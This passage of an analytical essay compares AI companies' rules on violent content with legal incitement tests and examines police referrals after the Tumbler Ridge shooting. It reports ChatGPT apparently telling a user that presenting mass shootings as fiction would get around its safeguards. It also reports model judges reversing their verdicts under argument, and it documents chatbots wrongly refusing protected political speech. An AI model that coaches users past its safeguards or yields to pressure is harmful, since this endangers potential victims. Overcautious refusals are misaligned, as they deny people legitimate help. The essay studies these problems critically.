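OpenAI also announced at the same time that ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even when a question looks harmless. Teenagers can still ask about preventing or de-escalating violence, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). For users of any age, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. Because a rule about fixation depends on a pattern, it would have suited Jaswant Singh Chail's three weeks of messages better than a test of imminence. But it could also flag a crime novelist who thinks about murder every day for a year while writing a book.

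### Anthropic, Google, Meta and MLCommons

Anthropic leaves more to its model's judgment. In the constitution it published in January 2026, it tells Claude to weigh how likely harm is given the plausible reasons for a request, how severe the harm would be, and whether the answer contains step-by-step instructions or general information. Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response for all of them. It should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million means harm, because they are so dangerous. This approach resembles Learned Hand's formula from *Dennis*, applied to a population of users rather than one speaker.

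Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI is much shorter. Users may not generate content that facilitates terrorism, violence or the incitement of violence, but Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. The policy uses the legal term "incitement" without any of the conditions that define it in law.

Meta's rules for posts follow the true-threat test much more closely than its rules for models do. Its violence and incitement standard for Facebook and Instagram covers calls for violence and credible threats, and uses context to separate real threats from casual remarks. The terms of use for Llama, a family of models that developers can download, simply prohibit inciting or promoting violence.

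MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, a safety benchmark that tests models' answers in twelve hazard categories. In the violent-crime category, an answer fails if it enables, encourages or endorses a violent crime. The rule against endorsement covers some opinions that American law protects.

| Rule | Intent | Imminence | Likelihood | Specificity | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
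| OpenAI, dangerous information (2025) | Not required | No | No | Yes, actionable steps | No exception |
| OpenAI, extremism (2025) | Not required | No | No | No | Not mentioned, though factual and critical discussion is allowed |
| OpenAI, past mass attacks (2026) | Irrelevant | No | No | Yes, weapons, their sources and comparisons of harm | The reason for asking does not matter |
| Anthropic, constitution (2026) | Weighed | Not a condition | Weighed across likely senders | Weighed | Weighed |
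| Google, prohibited uses (2024) | Not required | No | No | No | Possible exception for artistic work |
| Meta, posts | A stated intent can count | No | Partly, through credibility | Partly, through the target | Context counts |
| Meta, Llama | Not required | No | No | No | No stated exception |
| AILuminate, violent crimes | Not required | No | No | No | None in the category's definition |

None of these rules requires violence to be imminent before a model refuses. OpenAI uses imminence only in deciding whether to call the police. The rules make more use of specificity, probably because a model can check how specific its own answer is. When they consider intent, they mostly treat it as a reason to refuse something the model would otherwise write, whereas in court a lack of intent protects the speaker.

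### Written rules or past examples

A company also has to get its model to follow the rules. OpenAI admits that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*).

A company can explain a policy to a model by giving it written rules, as a civil-law country gives its judges a code, or by giving it past decisions, as in common law. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, using 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled every post by hand, and a third settled their disagreements.

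They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that really break the rules) with recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flags). If P is precision and R is recall, then:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best score with written rules was 0.60, by Google's Gemini 3.5. The best score with examples was 0.59, but examples roughly tripled the leading models' running time and cost. Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22.

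The researchers found that 27 of the random posts broke the rules. Gemini 3.5 caught about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 others (precision 0.55, recall 0.67). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 caught about 16 and wrongly flagged about 35.

Detailed rules helped considerably. Models given only short descriptions of the forbidden categories flagged far more posts than the human labellers did, and adding the details roughly halved the number they flagged. A policy as short as Google's might therefore lead to more wrongful refusals than a long one, although moderating posts differs from answering users. But models ignore much of a long policy. When the researchers asked the open model Gemma 4 to justify its decisions, it never cited about half of the policy's 177 rules.

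Violence was only a small part of this experiment. Bluesky mainly uses nine labels, including one for threats but none for incitement. Its software applies the pornography and nudity labels automatically, but human moderators handle threats.

### Telling intent from help

A legal test with several conditions works only if whoever applies it can judge each condition separately. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave four models the same texts and asked them to apply one criterion at a time. The criteria were offensive wording, the author's harmful intention, and practical help, such as steps a reader could copy. The texts came from four existing collections, one of which contains real conversations between users and chatbots.

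On a sample of 5,000 items from that collection, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro separated safe texts from unsafe ones with 90% accuracy and caught 99% of the unsafe texts. But it caught only 16% of the texts with a harmful intention when judging intention alone, and 29% of the texts that offered practical help when judging help alone. GPT-5.2 did better, catching 73% for intention and 65% for help. Across the collections, models tended to overreact to crude words in jokes and quotations. They also often gave the same answer about intention and help when the correct answers were different.

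The correct answers behind these figures came from another model, GPT-4.1, which scored each text on six features, and people checked only a sample. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be disagreements between two models. Newer models may do better.

Still, this confusion would be serious for violent fiction. The chemist's procedure in a thriller offers practical help without hostile intent, while a furious rant about the mayor may be hostile but offer no help. A model that confuses hostility with practical help will probably refuse the rant because it sounds dangerous and allow the procedure because it doesn't.

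### Exceptions and changing verdicts

Legal rules also have exceptions, and models handle those badly. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to write 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, and paired each with three policies averaging about 20 rules. Each tested model had to name exactly the rules that the conversation broke. In the easiest policies, each rule applied independently. The next level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed everything in invented concepts so models could not rely on what they already knew about safety. The best of the 15 models, GPT-5.5, found the exact set in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% of cases, from the easiest level to the hardest.

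This is a severe way to score, because one mistake in 20 spoils the answer. If a model judges each rule correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 right with probability a^20:

0.97^20 ≈ 0.54

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

0.90^20 ≈ 0.12

GPT-5.5's results therefore roughly match those of a model that gets each rule right about 97%, 95% and 90% of the time. A legal test is shorter, but a model that applied five conditions with 95% accuracy on each would still get at least one wrong in about 23% of cases. Not all of these mistakes would change the outcome.

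Users can also argue with a refusal. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models as judges on tasks such as deciding whether a text was safe or toxic. When the researchers repeated the question or made trivial changes, the models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts. When the researchers used scripted objections, such as a claim that three independent reviewers disagreed, the models changed 25% to 71%, depending on the model. When a second AI tried to persuade them over ten turns, they changed 62% to 91%. Where the researchers knew the right answer, the pressure moved far more verdicts away from it than towards it.

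The researchers chose items on which models were likely to be unsure, so ordinary requests would produce fewer reversals. A company can also reduce reversals by giving the decision to a separate classifier outside the conversation. A user could still write arguments into the text that the classifier reads, but could not see its verdict and keep arguing.

### How often people disagree

Human judges also disagree about incitement, even with full trial records and months to think. In *Hess* and the Strasbourg cases of Mehdi Zana, Kamil Tekin Sürek and Hüseyin Karataş, 22 of the 63 votes, or about 35%, went against the result. These four cases were unusually hard, but so are the requests that test a content policy. Judges were unanimous in other cases, such as those over Brandenburg's speech and Denis Leroy's cartoon.

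People without legal training may agree even less. In a 2016 experiment, Björn Ross and colleagues asked people to judge whether German tweets about refugees were hateful. Agreement was between 0.18 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Some participants had read Twitter's definition of hateful conduct, which included promoting violence, but this did not make their judgments more reliable. Majumdar and his co-authors reached 0.81 on a similar scale when labelling Bluesky posts as safe or unsafe, but they worked as a team, and much of their material was sexual and probably easier to classify.

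Splitting a legal question into smaller ones seems to help both people and models apply it. In 2022 Frederike Zufall and colleagues turned an EU law against inciting violence or hatred towards racial and religious groups into a labelling task. Deciding whether a post is a crime usually takes legal training, so they asked narrower questions, including whether the post was aimed at a protected group and what it did to that group. Laypeople could then label posts consistently, and models trained on the narrower questions did better than models trained on the final verdict. Both of those questions are about the text. The method would probably work less well for imminence or likelihood, which depend on facts about the audience that smaller questions can't supply.

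### How sure a company needs to be

Even if models applied legal tests perfectly, a company would have good reason not to demand as much proof as a court. Suppose p is the probability that a request is harmful, H is the harm done by fulfilling a harmful request, and C is the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing is the better choice when the expected harm of helping is greater than the expected cost of refusing:

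p × H > (1 − p) × C

This is the same as:

p > C / (C + H)

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, then C is 10 × H, and a court should convict only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%. For a model deciding whether to refuse a request, wrongly helping is the worse error. If helping a poisoner is 999 times as bad as refusing a novelist, the model should refuse when p is above 1 in 1,000.

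The formula strongly supports letting a model withhold a working method without proof of intent, imminence and likelihood, but it supports refusing advocacy less strongly. An essay defending armed revolution adds little to what any library already holds, so H is small, and C is larger than it looks.

### What refusals cost dissenters

A model repeats a wrongful refusal for everyone who makes a similar request, and a handful of companies supply most of the models people use. A party with money can hire a speechwriter, while a tenants' group or an exile movement may have only the chatbot. The company suffers almost none of this harm, and it will hear far more about any attack that follows a conversation with its model than about speeches that went unwritten because the model refused to help, so it will tend to set C too low.

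American judges built their tests largely to protect unpopular political speech, which is the best reason for a company to borrow from them. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* commits the company to letting people explore and debate "without arbitrary restrictions", however controversial the topic, while its models still refuse to give detailed instructions for building a bomb. This separates opinions from methods, roughly as the formula does.

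OpenAI's other rules are stricter about political content. Under the Model Spec of October 2025, ChatGPT may write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the speech addresses a general audience. But it should refuse to write posts that stir up anti-government feeling among Britons aged 18 to 25 by emphasising their economic anxieties. The company worries about manipulation, and experiments have shown that chatbots can shift political opinions. However, opposition parties also appeal to young people's money worries, and a court would treat such posts as ordinary protected speech.

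Free-speech researchers have criticised chatbot policies on similar grounds. In 2024 Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, examined six chatbots' rules on hate speech and misinformation and judged them too vague to meet international human rights standards. The chatbots refused more than 40% of 140 requests on controversial subjects. All six declined to write a post against letting transgender women compete in women's sports, while most would write one in favour.

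Companies have since replaced those models, and the requests were not about violence, but uneven treatment is still worth testing for. A company could give its model pairs of requests for equally fierce speeches, one for a left-wing cause and one for a right-wing cause, and count the refusals. The Supreme Court applied a similar principle of even treatment in *R.A.V.*, where it struck down a ban on fighting words that covered only certain subjects. A company can adopt this principle without adopting *Brandenburg*'s conditions, and its model can follow it without information about the audience.

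### Predictability and hard cases

Predictability is another reason to borrow legal tests, but the conditions alone provide only limited predictability, because judges who agree on the wording still disagree about the result. Lawyers learn what "imminent" means less from the word itself than from cases such as Hess v. Indiana, where a protester said "later," and NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware, which involved Charles Evers's boycott speeches.

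OpenAI's Model Spec includes example requests, each with a good answer and often a bad one. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model or the reader how to make difficult choices. Law reports rarely have this problem, because people seldom pay to appeal an easy case. An AI company could publish its own difficult cases, such as a villain's speech that its model should write and another that it should refuse, and explain the difference.

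## When a conversation should be reported to the police

AI companies mostly left imminence out of their rules on what a model may write, but OpenAI included it in its rule for calling the police. In June 2025, the company's reviewers applied that rule to the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and did not refer her to the police. Eight months later, she killed eight people. Survivors, bereaved families and the provincial government have since sued, arguing that OpenAI should have called the police. The courts' tests for violent speech offer limited help in writing a referral rule, because judges designed them to limit whom the state may punish, whereas a referral rule determines what the police find out and how early.

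### The account OpenAI banned

After OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account, human reviewers decided that she had broken the usage policies, and the company banned her. The reviewers also considered whether to tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in what it could see at the time.

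Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but it missed her, and the company found the account only after her name became public.

On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and younger half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). About two dozen other people were injured. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account.

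### Target, means and timing

Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the shooting, and O'Leary sent her letter two days later. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account under its current rules if it discovered the account today. The rules now recognise that a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts also help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary did not set out the old criteria, but her description of the new ones as "more flexible" implies that a missing date or target used to count heavily against a referral.

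Suppose a user writes over several weeks that he hates everyone at his old school, asks about earlier massacres and mentions that he now has a rifle, but never gives a date. A reviewer with a three-item checklist might close the file because the date is missing, although a person planning an attack has no particular reason to tell a chatbot when it will happen. Specificity is a good measure of how dangerous a model's answer is, but it works less well for judging users because they choose what to reveal.

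Fiction causes a similar difficulty. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar she could get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. If that is accurate, a reviewer reassured by a fictional setting would have been relying on something ChatGPT had suggested to her.

Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reported that it was unclear whether the new criteria would apply outside Canada. OpenAI described the same criteria in its April policy post without limiting them to any country.

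O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months" before her letter, so it had apparently started to loosen them before the attack. It had already banned the June account by then, and there is no sign that anyone reviewed it again. A company that lowers its reporting threshold could apply the new one to everyone it has banned for violence in the past year. That would mean rereading far fewer conversations than it already scans every day.

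### How early the police find out

The imminence requirement in incitement law protects speakers, partly because other people have time to answer them when the harm is not imminent. If a company reports conversations to the police only when an attack is imminent, other people learn of the danger later and have less time to act. In a private chat, the company may be the only one that knows of the danger until it makes a report.

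Reporting a conversation only when violence is imminent leaves the police with the fewest options. If they hear the night before an attack, they can do little except send armed officers to the door. With several months' notice, they can take much milder steps, such as talking to the family, involving a doctor or, in Canada, asking a judge for a warrant to seize weapons on safety grounds.

Requiring imminence is still useful because it is rough evidence of seriousness: someone who writes "tomorrow" is more likely to mean it than someone who writes "one day". The requirement also keeps many angry people from being reported to the police. But imminence is only one kind of evidence, and a detailed plan for next spring may be more credible than a drunken threat to act tonight.

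OpenAI still uses the word "imminent" but has given it a looser meaning. If the company would now refer to the police an account that it banned eight months before the attack, "imminent" cannot mean within hours or days. The Supreme Court of Canada interpreted the word similarly in *Smith v. Jones* (1999). A man in Vancouver had told a psychiatrist hired by his own lawyer that he planned to kill sex workers in one part of the city. The court allowed disclosure despite lawyer-client privilege because there was a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable group. It said that even a threat to kill someone in three years' time could count as imminent if it was detailed and convincing enough.

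The rule is sensible, but the word "imminent" is misleading. A user who reads that OpenAI reports "imminent" risks will probably think it tells the police only about attacks that are about to happen. "Serious and credible" would describe the current practice better.

### What the survivors and the province allege

Seven families and victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. On 2 September, students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints in federal court in San Francisco (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, NPR, 2026). The plaintiffs accuse the company of failing to warn the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting.

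They say that OpenAI's investigators found in June 2025 that the chats "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). According to the September complaints, Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision and denied that public relations played any role. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) quotes the complaints as calling OpenAI's silence a "conscious decision".

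British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September. The province also alleges that the company's leaders rejected their staff's advice, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history.

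These plaintiffs have an advantage over the widow who is suing over the Florida State University shooting, because people at OpenAI did look at the chats in their case. She has to argue that someone there should have looked at the gunman's. If the investigators reached the conclusion the plaintiffs describe, the plaintiffs don't have to argue that a record on a server amounts to knowledge. Their negligence claim is stronger than their aiding-and-abetting claim, which is still doubtful because an employee who fails to report a danger has not joined in the crime.

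The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). It could have, depending on what the police found, what they could legally do and whether the call still made a difference eight months later.

### OpenAI's motions to dismiss

By 18 September OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' suits. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports the company's argument that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. OpenAI also said that the shooting raised questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. It will probably raise these again in a defence on the facts, since each of these institutions might have stopped the shooter.

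OpenAI also argues that it had no duty to warn anyone. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relies on a TechCrunch report of 7 December, quotes the company as denying that it has the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. OpenAI makes a similar argument in the Florida State case.

The company also defends ChatGPT's behaviour. It says the model refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. That is a fair answer to the claim that ChatGPT gave her whatever she wanted, but a much weaker answer to the claim about the police, because a long record of refusals is evidence about the user and a reason to consider a report.

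OpenAI adds that after its updates in the autumn of 2025, she complained about the new answers and wrote that she would use another AI model. It says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. Those messages presumably came from the second account, since the company had banned the first in June. Refusals and bans are limited because both can send a dangerous user to another product, where the first company can no longer see her messages.

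On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chats secret. She ordered the amended complaints and most of the related briefs onto the public docket on 8 December, with narrow redactions for material such as weapons guidance. The parties still had to negotiate over the complete logs. OpenAI had based its request partly on the RCMP's investigation, but The Canadian Press reports that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it.

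Corley's order matters for referrals in general because she found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. The Act, which OpenAI had cited, is a US law that restricts companies from disclosing their users' messages, with an exception for emergencies in which someone may die or suffer serious injury. If the Act does not apply, companies would not have to meet its emergency standard before sending a chat to the police, and users' privacy would depend mainly on the companies' own policies and any other privacy law that applies.

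### Tarasoff and the identifiable victim

The duty OpenAI says it does not have comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

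American law does not usually require people to control someone else's conduct or to warn those he may hurt. The California Supreme Court made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with patients. A therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else. The majority reasoned that confidentiality must give way when the public is in danger.

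The Tarasoff case is a reason for caution about British Columbia's telephone call, because the killer's therapist did call the police and Tarasoff was still killed.

In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court made an identifiable victim a firm condition of the duty to warn. A county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, without saying which child. Within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The court found that the county had no duty to warn, partly because a general warning to every parent in the area would have done little good. California's legislature later added a similar condition to its law on therapists' liability.

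Requiring an identifiable victim makes sense for a therapist deciding whom to telephone. It fits chatbots badly, because a company's most practical step is to tell the police, who can visit the person making the threat without knowing a victim's name. Under a strict version, OpenAI would have a duty when a user threatens his former girlfriend but none when he threatens an unnamed crowd, even though the second plan may kill far more people. The plaintiffs' phrase "real people" seems meant to come close to the requirement without naming anyone. The Canadian court's "identifiable person or group" would suit the plaintiffs better, since the students of one school are a group.

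OpenAI has a stronger argument that its relationship with users differs from a therapist's with patients. A therapist accepts a particular patient, has training in assessing danger and can ask further questions at the next session. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and no profession has settled standards for judging a stranger's dangerousness from chat logs. But OpenAI chose to employ investigators to make these judgments, and American courts sometimes hold that a person who takes on a protective task must perform it with care. Altman has also argued publicly that conversations with AI deserve some of the legal privacy of conversations with doctors and lawyers. If legislators agreed, they could reasonably attach the limits on that privacy, including the *Tarasoff* duty.

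A duty to report that depended only on what a company's reviewers had read would reward companies that employ no reviewers.

### A hundred attackers among a billion users

Attackers are so rare that even an excellent detector will mostly flag harmless people. Take some invented numbers. A chatbot has a billion users, and 100 of them are planning a real attack. The detector catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else:

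True alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99

False alarms: 999,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

The chance that a flagged user is an attacker is 99 / 1,000,099, or about 1 in 10,000. If a company reported every flagged user to the police without reviewing them first, it would report a million innocent people, and the police would struggle to find the 99 attackers among them.

Detection is still useful. The chance that any given user is an attacker is 1 in 10 million, and an alarm raises it about a thousandfold. At ten minutes per alarm, fewer than 100 full-time reviewers could read all of the alarms in a year. OpenAI's process broadly suits this task. An automated system flags conversations, trained staff review them, and the worst cases are then investigated in depth.

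Suppose each of the two human stages passes on 90% of the attackers and 1% of the harmless users who reach it.

| Stage | Attackers left | Harmless users left | Chance that a remaining user is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated detector | 99 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Human review | 89 | 10,000 | 1 in 113 |
| In-depth investigation | 80 | 100 | 4 in 9 |

The company would then make about 180 referrals, and nearly half would be right. That estimate is far too optimistic because the stages' mistakes are not independent. The detector, the reviewer and the investigator may all flag a crime novelist, or a lonely man who writes out his revenge fantasies, for the same reasons. Nobody has enough examples of real attackers to know whether a detector catches 99% of them, and some attackers never mention their plans to a chatbot.

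If the investigators in the example lowered their threshold and referred 95% of the attackers and 5% of the harmless users, they would report about 85 attackers instead of about 80, and 500 harmless people instead of 100. They would report roughly 90 more innocent people for each additional attacker. Many people would accept this to have a chance of stopping a school shooting, provided that a referral usually leads to a calm conversation at the door.

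### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI disclosed on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It has hundreds of millions of users, so that is at most about one referral per million users, and the company clearly filters alarms before forwarding them.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the reports, how many concerned particular people, or how many led to arrests or charges. OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference the looser criteria made. It also did not say how many cases its investigators considered but decided not to report, a group that would include any new case like Tumbler Ridge.

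OpenAI said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One was about a stalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accuse the farmer of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty.

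If the accusation is true, this is a good example of what an early report can do. But the lawyer also says that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. That would be a serious omission, because "Yes, do it" could be answering an offer to write the next chapter or a question about a real child. A company that reports a conversation should send both sides.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with anonymised examples and relevant data. Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans. The most useful additions would be the number of referrals that the police judged to be mistaken and the number of attackers whose accounts the company had reviewed but not reported.

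### The surveillance objection and the victims' reply

*OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) describes the dispute as one between reporting threats and protecting users' confidentiality. The privacy concern begins long before any report to the police, because to find a hundred attackers a company has to scan everyone's conversations, including what people write about their marriages and illnesses. The police would normally need a warrant to read such messages, but if a company reads them on its own initiative and passes them on, no judge has checked whether there was good reason to look.

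A second worry is that people will stop confiding. Justice William Clark argued in his *Tarasoff* dissent that patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts, and that more violence would follow. His argument applies quite well to chatbots. A man who tells ChatGPT about his rage may get a suggestion to see a doctor. If he fears being reported, he may tell nobody, or switch to a downloadable model with no reviewers. The Florida woman whom deputies arrested after Anthropic reported her messages said she used AI like a diary. Silencing such users is a serious possibility, but nobody has measured how many a visible reporting policy would silence.

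Most mistaken referrals would be of people who are mentally ill, very angry or fond of violent fiction, and a visit from armed police is itself dangerous for some of them.

The victims reply that none of this protected anyone in June 2025. OpenAI had already scanned Van Rootselaar's messages, its employees had read them, and the company had thought them bad enough to end her access. Its silence therefore kept the messages private only from people who might have intervened. Jay Edelson, the lawyer for many of the plaintiffs, also rejects the comparison with an ordinary search for where to buy a gun because, he says, "the chatbot is helping plan murders".

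The reply is convincing for that account. The objection to mass scanning applies to the first stage, and it is much weaker once trained investigators have read a conversation and concluded that the threat is credible. It remains strong against any rule that would send conversations to the police when only a classifier has judged them, or that would let a company report people for extreme opinions. A company can respect both arguments by keeping its detectors narrow, requiring a human investigation before every referral, and barring executives from overruling the investigators' conclusion without recording why.

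### Laws that would require a report

The Canadian government regarded the decision not to report Van Rootselaar as a failure. Engadget reports that it threatened to regulate chatbots if companies could not show that they had proper safeguards, a broader demand than a duty to call the police. OpenAI promised, among other measures, a direct point of contact for Canadian police. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs the nonprofit Maiden Labs, told NPR that the case shows the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

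Existing American reporting laws cover related problems. Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, but not to search for it. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a dangerous loss of control over a model, but a single user's plan to attack a school would not normally qualify as one.

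In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The article covers crimes that are "likely to take place" and has no separate imminence condition. It is uncertain whether a private chatbot counts as a hosting service, which also makes it unclear whether much of the rest of the Act applies.

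A Canadian or American legislature could borrow that structure and apply it to chatbots by name, but it should leave out a duty to search. In the United States, a company that scans messages because the law orders it to may count as a government agent under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and defendants could then ask courts to exclude the evidence. The legislature should also set the penalties as carefully as the threshold. If a company faces a large fine for every missed attacker and nothing for a mistaken report, it will protect itself by reporting thousands of people, and the police will have to find the dangerous ones among them.
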